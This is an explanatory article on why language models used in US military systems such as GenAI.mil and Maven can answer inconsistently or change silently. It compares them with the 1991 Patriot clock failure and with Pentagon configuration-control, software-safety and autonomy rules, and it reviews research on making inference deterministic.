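# Nondeterminism and silent version changes in language models used in military systems

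## How a language model answers, and what can change between test and use

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what should come next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on such models. The US military put one on its classified networks in late 2024. By autumn 2026, more than a million of its service members, civilian staff and contractors had used one at work. They used the models mostly for paperwork, but also within the software that helps commanders choose targets.

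Armed forces test equipment before they rely on it, and the tests are useful because the equipment behaves the same way in the field. A language model may not, for two reasons. It can give different outputs for identical inputs and settings, which engineers call nondeterminism. Its supplier can also make a silent change, altering the model or something around it in a way that affects its behavior, without telling the user.

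### Where the US military uses language models

Military personnel use language models mostly for clerical work. GenAI.mil, a portal that the Department of Defense (the Department of War, in the Trump administration's usage) opened in December 2025, gives them commercial models for this work. Google's Gemini came first, and ChatGPT and Grok followed on August 31, 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. OpenAI had published *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) more than six months earlier, on February 9, and Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, mentions months of security testing in between.

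*GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quoted an official in September who put the portal's users at 1.7 million out of 3 million personnel, with about half a million of them using it nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher count at almost the same time. One week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever logged on, so one of the figures must be out of date or count something else.

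The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, is used closer to combat. It combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up target selection. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. It also quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, crediting Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. That number is for Maven as a whole and doesn't show how much a language model contributed. Stanley told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

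Until 2026 the language model inside Maven was Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon ordered its removal after a dispute over contract terms, and an appeals court upheld the blacklisting of the company in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It is less clear when the removal took effect. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The BBC's sources said that Claude remained in use until early October, including for operations against Iran, according to a Taiwanese news report (吳, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, 2026). BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar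 las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) names Maven as the system through which the department used Claude on intelligence data. An outsider cannot tell from these accounts which model produced a given Maven answer in the summer of 2026.

A language model can shape a list of targets without being connected to a weapon. In March 2026 Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the Pentagon used Claude much like a chatbot. She said it sat "on top" of existing software and had no connection to "effectors", so it could not set off a weapon. This may well have been an exact account of how Claude was connected, but it understates Claude's influence. Around the same time, Capital Brief relayed a Washington Post report that Claude was part of Maven while Maven supplied real-time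 targeting and target priorities for the Iran campaign.

Part of Kahn's description is now out of date, since Claude is gone and the word "chatbot" fits its successors less well. According to the official count that Harper cites, personnel have built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil. An agent is a model that carries out tasks in several steps, often by operating other software. But one official told Vincent that the portal offers no way to build agents, so the count may include fairly simple things. The department also plans to extend the newest commercial models across its secret and top-secret networks. None of the officials in Harper's and Vincent's September reports described a language model connected to a weapon, and none ruled one out. Eisner (2026) reported in October, in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, that a congressional watchdog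 had found that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines, but that finding concerns AI in general.

### From prompt to token

When a user sends a request (the prompt), software first cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of one. The model combines these with its weights, the numbers that training fixed, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. A higher score marks a likelier continuation. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

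p(i) = exp(s(i) / T) / Σ exp(s(j) / T)

Here s(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose the prompt is "The convoy leaves at" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
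| dawn | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 100% |
| noon | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0% |
| dusk | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0% |

At temperature 1, the software chooses a token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, which is called sampling. It writes "dawn" if the number is below 0.665, "noon" if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and "dusk" if it is higher. Of 1,000 identical requests, about 665 would return "dawn", 245 "noon" and 90 "dusk". At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the token with the highest score. All 1,000 requests should then return "dawn".

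At temperature 0, the model gives the same answer every time, provided its token scores are the same every time. Computers round as they calculate, and a slight difference in rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. Temperature 0 also doesn't make the answer more accurate. If the convoy leaves at noon, the model is wrong 1,000 times in 1,000 at temperature 0, compared with about 755 times at temperature 1.

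An answer usually runs to hundreds of tokens. The software adds each chosen token to the prompt and runs the model again, so an early "noon" becomes part of the text used to choose every later token. If the most likely token had a probability of 99 percent at every step, a 200-token answer would use the most likely token throughout only about 13 percent of the time. Most of the other choices would be harmless changes of phrasing, but a few might change a time or a place, and the probabilities alone do not show which.

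### The layers of a fielded model

Users in the field reach a model's weights only through several other components, and a change in any of them can change the answer.

| Layer | What it does | Does a version name normally cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how input becomes output | Yes, if the name is specific enough |
| Number format | Sets how precisely the computer stores the weights; a coarser format is cheaper and shifts the scores slightly | Seldom, though names of downloadable models sometimes include it |
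| Serving software | Runs the model, groups users' requests and returns the answers | No |
| Hardware | Does the arithmetic; different chips can round differently | No |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions ahead of every request | No |
| Retrieved documents | Add text from a search to the prompt | No |
| Connected tools | Let the model query a database or run a program | No |
| Safety filters | Block or alter some requests and answers | No |

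The "yes" in the top row depends on how specific the name is. A name with a date or a build number can identify one set of weights, but "ChatGPT" cannot, because OpenAI has run many different models under that name. Officials tend to use the less specific kind of name. Michael, for example, told reporters that Maven's users had seen "the newer versions" of ChatGPT and preferred them to Claude. A customer who wants more certainty can ask for a pinned version, which stays fixed when the supplier releases new ones. Pinning normally fixes only the weights, though, so the items in the lower rows of the table can still change.

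The items in those rows do change in military systems. When the Pentagon announced its ChatGPT, it promised "additional features sequenced over time", in a statement Vincent quotes, so the product will change on schedule and keep its name. Maven used multiple prompts and workflows that its builders had made with Claude, according to a Reuters report cited by The Jerusalem Post. Anyone who replaces Claude with another model must either keep prompts written for Claude or rewrite them. Either way, users no longer have the combination of model and prompts that earlier users had learned to trust.

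### Chance, wording and replacement

An answer in the field can therefore differ from an answer in the test for three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

Chance is the easiest source of variation to measure, because a tester can send the same request many times and count the answers. It also makes comparing one answer with another nearly useless for detecting a change. In the convoy example, two runs of the same model at temperature 1 disagree 49 percent of the time, so a user who gets "dawn" on Monday and "noon" on Tuesday has learned almost nothing about whether anyone changed the system overnight. Detecting a real change takes many runs. If an update lowered the share of "dawn" answers from 66.5 to 60 percent, a tester would need roughly 860 runs before the update and 860 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

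Prompt sensitivity is a change in the answer caused by rewording or reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning. Setting the temperature to 0 does not prevent it, because a rephrased prompt is a different input and produces different scores for the possible next tokens. Prompt sensitivity is also hard to test for. A tester can try fifty phrasings, but soldiers will use others, and there is no complete list of phrasings from which to draw a fair sample.

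A patient tester can estimate the effects of chance and prompt sensitivity because both are present during the test, but no testing can measure a replacement model that hasn't arrived yet. The technical change is quick, and a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models is "simple". Users take longer to adjust because each model fails in its own way, and experienced users learn which outputs to double-check. After a swap, they keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes others. Michael's evidence that the move from Claude went well was that users liked ChatGPT better and found Grok "way faster", which may be true but doesn't show how often either model makes mistakes.

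### What a test result can support

Engineers have long managed changes to systems through configuration control, which means recording exactly what a system consists of and approving every change to it. They judge later changes against a baseline, the system's approved and recorded state. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a system, in a stated configuration, is fit for a stated use.

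All of this assumes that somebody can state the configuration and that the finding concerns the property that matters. The Impact Level 5 approval that ChatGPT and Grok received for GenAI.mil concerns whether a computing environment may hold sensitive unclassified data, not whether the answers are correct or repeatable. In its *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* of December 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) listed "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the technology's problems at the time and said that purchasing rules designed around hardware hindered continuous testing. CDAO also wanted users to understand a model's limits before relying on it for anything critical to safety. Models have improved greatly since then, but each improved version still differs from the one that was tested.

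If a tester sends one request 300 times and finds no serious error, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate of serious errors is below about 1 percent. If half a million users each send that request once a day, there could still be up to about 5,000 serious errors a day. The bound also applies only to the exact wording and set of layers tested. Anyone certifying such a component has to ask how much of the bound still holds once a user rephrases the request or a supplier replaces one of the layers.

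## The 1991 Patriot failure and the rules written for fixed weapons software

The US military's rules for weapons software are mostly written for fixed programs, which produce the same outputs from the same inputs and change behavior only when somebody installs a new release. Such programs can still fail, as the Patriot air defense system did in 1991. Its clock lost less than a ten-millionth of a second at every tick, and the error added up until a battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers. But because the program was fixed, investigators could find the exact cause and engineers could remove it.

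### A tenth of a second in 24 bits

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a U.S. Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A Patriot battery protecting the air base there had failed to track the missile and never engaged it. Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, investigated. Its report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

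When a Patriot's radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next. It then examines only that region of the sky, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the computer treats it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time, so an error in the time moves the gate.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. The computer had to convert that count into seconds, and its registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, were only 24 bits long. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. It runs 0.0001100110011... without end, and cutting it short makes it slightly too small. If one of the 24 bits holds the sign and the other 23 hold the fraction, the arithmetic is:

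stored value of one tenth = 838,860 / 8,388,608 = 0.0999999046

error per tick = 0.1 − 0.0999999046 = 0.0000000954 seconds

ticks in 100 hours = 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000

error after 100 hours = 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 = 0.343 seconds

GAO lists the error by hours of running instead of by ticks and gives the same figure for 100 hours, 0.3433 seconds. Israeli users had measured a 20 percent shift in the range gate after 8 hours. The last column of the table scales that measurement in proportion to running time.

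| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (meters) | Shift in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250 |

Patriot engineers told GAO that the system loses a Scud once the range gate's shift reaches 50 percent, which happens after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The distances in the table imply that a Scud travels at about 2,000 meters per second, but elsewhere GAO gives its speed as 3,750 miles per hour (1,676 meters per second). At the lower speed, the gate would have been off by 575 meters instead of 687, which is still far too much.

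A prediction depends on the time between two radar detections, so if both times are wrong by nearly the same amount, the errors should cancel. The computer scientist Robert Skeel explained in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) why they did not. Programmers adapting the Patriot to fast missiles had added a more accurate way of converting time, but not everywhere the program needed it, so the computer subtracted times that had different errors. If Skeel is right, the inaccuracy became dangerous only because the improvement was incomplete.

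### Finding the fault and delivering the correction

GAO's investigators were able to check the Army's explanation themselves. They examined the program, down to the machine instructions that caused the inaccuracy, and repeated the key calculations to check the Army's correction. They also took part in simulated Scud interceptions at the Army's test facility in Huntsville, Alabama. Every Patriot with the same program and running time had the same clock error, so one careful calculation applied to all of them, and the investigators did not need statistics.

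Determinism helped less before the failure. The Patriot's designers had expected it to fight Soviet aircraft in Europe that flew at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to move after a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia and Israel it stayed in place and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. A one-hour test would have shown a shift of 7 meters, and repeating it would have given the same result. Holding a version fixed keeps its test results valid, but only for the conditions tested.

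The Army learned of the problem on February 11, two weeks before the attack, when the office in charge of the Patriot received the Israeli measurements. The office released a corrected version of the software on February 16. On February 21 it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but it didn't say how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the Scud struck.

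Soldiers died while an approved correction was on its way, but delivery caused more of the delay than the controlled change process did. The Army took five days to analyze the data, change the program and release it. Delivery took another ten, which Army officials blamed on the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime. A network connection would remove most of that delivery time today. The Army modified the software six times during the conflict, and each time a battery had to shut down for at least an hour or two for installation.

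Restarting the system was a much easier remedy. It took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so a restart every few hours would have kept the gate close to the target. Users only needed to know the limit of about 20 hours, which can be calculated from the Israeli data (8 hours × 50 / 20). GAO found that Army officials never made that calculation because they assumed nobody ran a Patriot for that long.

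The evidence came from Israel because Israeli commanders attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders also had portable recorders but chose not to use them, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down. The equivalent for a language model would be a log of every prompt and answer, with the exact model version and settings. Such a log would not show why a model erred as clearly as the Patriot's code showed why it failed, but without one an investigator could not even repeat the request.

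### How configuration control works

An army can send a correction to every battery only if it knows which software each one is running. Configuration control keeps a record of this. The main references are SAE EIA-649, an industry standard (revision C, 2019), and MIL-HDBK-61, a Pentagon handbook (revision B, 2020). The handbook is guidance, so a supplier must follow these practices only if its contract includes them.

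Engineers first choose configuration items, the parts they track separately. In a Patriot battery, these might include the radar, the launchers and the program in the weapons control computer. Each item gets an identifier, a version and documents that describe it.

They then set three baselines. The functional baseline records what the whole system must do, such as intercept a missile of a certain speed. The allocated baseline divides those requirements among the items, so the tracking program might have to predict a position to within a certain distance. The product baseline records the approved design of each item, including the released code if the item is software. Nobody will check whether a battery stays accurate for 100 hours unless that requirement has been written down.

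Once a baseline exists, no engineer may alter it alone. Whoever wants a change writes a proposal that gives the reason, the items affected, the cost and the tests needed. A change board, usually with members from engineering, testing, supply and training, reviews the proposal. The customer's board decides on changes that affect performance, safety or the connections between items, while the supplier can usually approve minor corrections itself. An approved change produces a new version, and the status records show which sites have received it.

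Two kinds of audit compare the records with the product. In a functional audit, reviewers check test results against the requirements. In a physical audit, they check that the product matches its documents, which for software means confirming that the delivered program is the approved one.

A physical audit of a model's weights is easy if the customer has the file. An engineer can compute the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and compare it with the one on record. Few pieces of hardware can be checked so exactly. A customer who reaches the model through the supplier's servers cannot do this and has to trust the supplier. The layers around the weights also need their own entries in the record.

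The change board has a harder job with a language model. A board considering the Patriot correction could read the altered instructions and work out their effect on the range gate. When a supplier retrains a model, billions of weights may change, and comparing the old and new files does not show which answers will differ. The board has to rely on test results, and each test needs many runs if the model's answers vary. Varying answers also complicate functional audits. A reviewer can no longer simply ask whether the model meets a requirement, and somebody has to decide how often it may fail.

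### Rigor instead of a failure rate

For hardware, safety engineers usually combine the severity of an accident with its probability. They can estimate how often a valve sticks from the history of similar valves. MIL-STD-882E, the 2012 edition of the Pentagon's system safety standard, takes a different approach to software. It explains that engineers cannot estimate a program's probability of failure from historical data, because programmers generally write each program for one application.

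The Patriot's clock error occurred on every run and grew with running time, so the chance of missing a Scud was close to zero after one hour and close to one after 100 hours. A failure rate measured in short tests would have been accurate only for short runs and would not have predicted the failure at Dhahran.

Under the standard, engineers instead decide how much work a piece of software needs before anyone relies on it. They rate the severity of the worst accident it could contribute to, from negligible to catastrophic. Any death counts as catastrophic. They also rate how much control the software has. Together, the two ratings determine the level of work required, from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

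| Software's degree of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: acts with no chance for anyone to intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows a warning that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: needs someone or something else to complete the action, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
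| Influential: gives an operator information for a decision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At level 1, engineers must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. Level 2 doesn't require the code analysis, and level 3 doesn't require the design analysis either. Level 4 requires only safety testing, and level 5 requires no safety analysis or testing. Analyzing code can catch errors that tests miss. A reviewer who read the Patriot's time conversion code could have found the shortened fraction without running the system for 100 hours.

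Engineers can do some of this work on a system that contains a language model. They can analyze its architecture, including where the model's output goes and whether separate software can block a dangerous answer. They can also read the serving software's code. However, they cannot do two of the tasks on the model's weights.

In conventional software, engineers trace each requirement to the lines of code that fulfill it and the tests that check it. They can also trace backward from the code to find functions that nobody asked for. If a language model is required never to propose a hospital as a target, no identifiable group of weights carries out that rule, and the same weights hold countless abilities that no requirement mentions. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of neural networks, can often tell what a part of a model responds to, but that falls well short of proving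 that the model will obey a rule for every possible request.

The other is analyzing the code. A reviewer of ordinary software can read its conditions and branches, and a tester can measure what share of them the tests have run. A language model's weights are a long list of numbers with no conditions to read. In many models every request uses all of them, so a single request would cover 100 percent of the "code" and prove almost nothing.

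A program can still go ahead if it skips the required work. At level 1, its managers must record the software's contribution to the risk as high, then either pay for the missing work or ask a senior official to formally accept the risk. If a model directly controlled something lethal, no amount of money would make a complete analysis of its weights possible, so the program could go ahead only if the official accepted the risk.

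The standard uses analysis instead of failure rates because conventional software can be analyzed and a meaningful failure rate for it is hard to get. Language models mostly can't be analyzed this way, but anyone can measure how often one fails on a given set of requests. That rate can still mislead, since a Patriot tested for an hour at a time would also have had a very low failure rate.

One way around the problem is to give the model less control. A model that only supplies information for an operator's decision would usually count as influential. It would then need level 3 work, which involves no code analysis, even if a mistake could kill someone. Claude, which Kahn described as unconnected to weapons, would seem to belong in this category. But the category depends on how operators use the model's answers as well as on what the model is connected to. By the Pentagon's count, Maven helped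 to strike about 340 targets a day in the war with Iran. Nobody has published how long operators spent on each target or how often they rejected a suggestion. If operators seldom have time to check, the model has more control than its connections imply.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

The Pentagon has a separate policy for weapons that select targets, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once an operator has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must pass realistic tests before use, and the directive cites MIL-STD-882E on safety.

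After the first round of operational testing, any further change to the system must undergo "appropriate" checks to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. The 2012 edition specified regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to see whether anything that worked has stopped working. The 2023 edition has the same aim but drops the term. It calls for the "best-available DoD means and methods", with automated tools where feasible, which gives testers more choice of method.

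Testers must also look for new operating states. The directive defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status. Simple examples would be searching, tracking and holding fire. The Pentagon's chief of operational testing directs additional tests for each new or revised state. A change to the state transition matrix, which describes which states can lead to which others, may require new operational testing of the whole weapon.

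This works well for a machine with a short list of modes. A language model has too many conditions to list, because each text it might receive puts it in a different one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Engineers could ignore the model's inner workings and list only the weapon's modes, but then replacing the model might not change the list. If the new model moved the weapon from tracking to engaging ten times as often as the old one did, the matrix would stay the same, because it records which transitions are possible, not how often they happen. The general duty to test every change would still apply, but the clause about whole-system testing might not.

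Besides testing, some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from a slightly different three before use. A modified version goes through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, so much that the approval no longer covers it. The directive sets no measure of a substantial difference. A program office that replaced one language model with another could argue for a new review because every weight was new, or against one because the algorithm still did the same job. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs the review.

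Many weapons are exempt from these reviews but must still be tested. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons and certain defensive systems that an operator supervises. A Patriot firing automatically at incoming missiles appears to fall into the second group. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, but cannot waive the testing requirements.

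The directive also addresses the problem of slow delivery seen at Dhahran. Before a weapon enters use, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. For conventional software, quick corrections are fairly compatible with retesting, because engineers can trace the effects of a small change. Retraining a model to remove one fault may alter its behavior elsewhere, so the faster engineers can change it, the more often they need to repeat the tests.

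Operators also need to keep up with the changes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the directive calls for training and doctrine that help commanders and operators understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, with periodic review. A new model can make that training out of date immediately, even if the model passes every test.

A newer edition may have replaced the 2023 directive. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. It was not revised in 2025; Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* dates the last update to January 2023. The 90 days ran out on September 3,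 which matches the early-September deadline in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Reports from that summer describe the order and the arguments about it but no finished text.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the timetable and asked the Pentagon how it would prevent such a "compressed" rewrite from causing unintended harm to Americans and allies, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). His worry is reasonable, but keeping the old text also has drawbacks, since its testing rules suit programs with a few known states better than they suit language models.

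### Language models outside the directive

Most military uses of language models fall outside Directive 3000.09 because it covers only weapon systems. It does not apply to GenAI.mil and its clerical work, or to models that translate documents or summarize intelligence. The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles, so a model could steer a surveillance drone without coming under it. Cyber capabilities are exempt even if they are autonomous, so the directive does not cover a model that breaks into an enemy's network.

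It is harder to tell whether the testing rules cover target selection. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that identify potential targets, point them out to operators or rank targets already selected. If a language model did this inside a missile launcher, the testing rules would apply. If it did the same work in a separate program on a commander's screen, the department could classify the program as decision support rather than a weapon, even though the same error could put the wrong building on the target list.

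Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what the central term, "autonomous weapons", means. CSIS proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would include targeting software wherever it ran. Testers would also have to examine a far larger system after each change, with parts from many suppliers that update on different schedules.

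Some lawmakers want to close the gap without redefining weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another Washington research group, told the magazine that this would be a "big change", which implies that such software is largely outside the directive now. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked which staff the Pentagon had assigned to reduce civilian harm from "AI-enabled decision support systems" as well as from weapons.

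## One thousand identical requests with randomness switched off

On most servers, a language model can answer identical requests differently even at temperature 0, the setting that should make its answers repeatable. This happens because the token scores vary slightly with the number of requests the server is handling, which occasionally changes which token scores highest.

### Eighty versions of one answer

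The best-known demonstration comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, with the temperature set to 0. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long.

The 1,000 requests produced 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match in full less than 8 percent of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and split at the 103rd, in the middle of a sentence about the physicist's birth. There, 992 answers gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", both of which are correct. The other differences appeared later in the text.

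The lab counted the versions but did not grade them, so the experiment doesn't show how often the facts changed along with the wording. School mathematics problems are easier to grade. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave two models the same 1,319 problems at temperature 0 while the server was lightly loaded, busy and overloaded. The text of Qwen3-30B-A3B's solution changed with the load on 790 problems, and its final answer changed on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 and the answer on 16. Accuracy hardly changed. Qwen's stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent because the answers that became right nearly offset those that became wrong, so a tester who looked only at the overall score would have missed these changes.

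A small change matters more when the output is an instruction to another program, as it often is with agents. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) had a model write such instructions for 188 queries and varied only the other requests on the server. Two of the 188 changed.

### How other users' traffic changes a sum

Computers keep a limited number of significant digits and round off the rest. Many language models run in a 16-bit number format, bfloat16, that keeps only two or three decimal digits. Suppose a computer keeps three and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. The exact sum is 1,012, which rounds to 1,010. The computer may or may not get that, depending on the order in which it adds:

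From left to right: 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, rounded to 1,000. The same happens with the second 4 and the third. Result: 1,000.

If the numbers are added in pairs, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and 4 + 4 is 8. Adding those two results gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Calculating with more digits makes the differences smaller but doesn't remove them. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero, summed them at much higher precision in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different results, all of them tiny.

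Running a language model mostly means adding up long lists of numbers. Graphics processors (GPUs), chips with many small processors side by side, do this work. To keep them all busy, the serving software handles several users' requests together in a batch. Requests join and leave the batch between tokens, so its size keeps changing.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequence with two processors and requests that each need a sum of four numbers. If there is only one request, the software splits its sum to keep both processors busy. Each adds a pair, and the software combines the two results. If there are four requests, both processors have enough work without splitting sums, so each takes whole requests and adds their numbers from left to right. With the numbers above, the same request would get 1,010 on a quiet server and 1,000 on a busy one. The difference comes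 only from the software choosing the faster way to divide the work, and no information leaks between users.

Most such differences are harmless because the leading token is usually well ahead. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the two highest scores at 2.6 million points in models' answers. The gap was below 0.1 at about 1 percent of those points. If only those two tokens were possible, their probabilities would be closer than 52.5 to 47.5 percent. An answer of 1,000 tokens would contain about ten such near-ties, and rounding has to reverse only one of them for the text to diverge.

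In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, then ran them again under ordinary traffic. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they diverged almost at once, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it.

Users cannot see or control how many other people are using the server. If GenAI.mil's suppliers serve their models in the usual way, the same prompt will go through different calculations on a quiet Sunday than in a crisis, when many more people log on. Xin and colleagues' results give no sign that a busy server is less accurate, but a tester working on a quiet one may never see some of the answers that users will get in a crisis.

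### Why processor timing is mostly not the cause

Engineers used to give a different explanation. A GPU's processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, so if the chip adds up their results as they arrive, it adds them in an unpredictable order too. The programmer Willison (2025) wrote of having believed this "like many others".

Some GPU programs combine partial sums in the order they arrive, but according to Thinking Machines Lab, the programs that run a trained language model almost never do. Either one processor completes a whole sum, or the program combines partial sums in a fixed order. The lab multiplied the same two large tables of random numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit, even though the processors were running in parallel. It then calculated one row by itself and again as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results differed,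 and repeating the comparison on the same setup should produce the same difference.

So the server is deterministic, in the sense that exactly the same set of requests would produce the same answers. It looks random to each user because the set never repeats. Batch size causes the variation, so engineers can fix the way the software divides each sum. They would have to slow the processors down or make them wait for each other only if timing were the cause.

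The batch doesn't explain every case. Qi and colleagues repeated a single request at temperature 0 on an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, with nothing else on the server, and still got more than one text. The variation disappeared when they switched off one of Nvidia's standard components. They did not establish why that component varied, so timing may have played a part.

### Making the answer independent of the batch

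The solution is to add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Engineers call such a calculation batch-invariant. Three operations that involve long sums have to be made batch-invariant. The hardest is attention, in which the model weighs all the earlier tokens. Its sums grow with the length of the text and would take a single processor too long, so serving software normally splits them into as many pieces as will keep the processors busy. It might split a text of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 one time and two of 500 another. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number. With a size of 256, a text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

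With this fix, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of 50 trials each. The normal mode produced between 1 and 18 different outputs per test, while the deterministic mode always produced one.

Making answers repeatable slows the software because it can no longer choose the fastest way to divide the work. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together in SGLang and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, all of them had to use the slower calculation, and the total fell to about 415 tokens per second.

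Four groups looked for methods that need less computation in 2026. Gond and colleagues run the model at full speed, then recheck short stretches of its output in a fixed way and regenerate the text from the first token that doesn't match. They do this only for requests that need it. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then pad every batch with dummy entries to a constant size. Qi and colleagues also fix the size and layout of the batch, but process the prompts together. Xin and colleagues keep most of the fast calculations and fix which ones the software uses.

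| Measured by | Method | Cost compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | First batch-invariant version, in vLLM | 55 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short answers, or 42 after an improvement |
| LMSYS | SGLang's deterministic mode | About 34 percent longer on average |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang's mode, with one request in 11 needing it | 56 percent fewer tokens per second |
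| Zhao and colleagues | Batch-invariant calculation | 88.4 milliseconds per step instead of 19.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Padding to a constant batch size | 32.6 milliseconds per step instead of 19.4 |
| Xin and colleagues | Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token |
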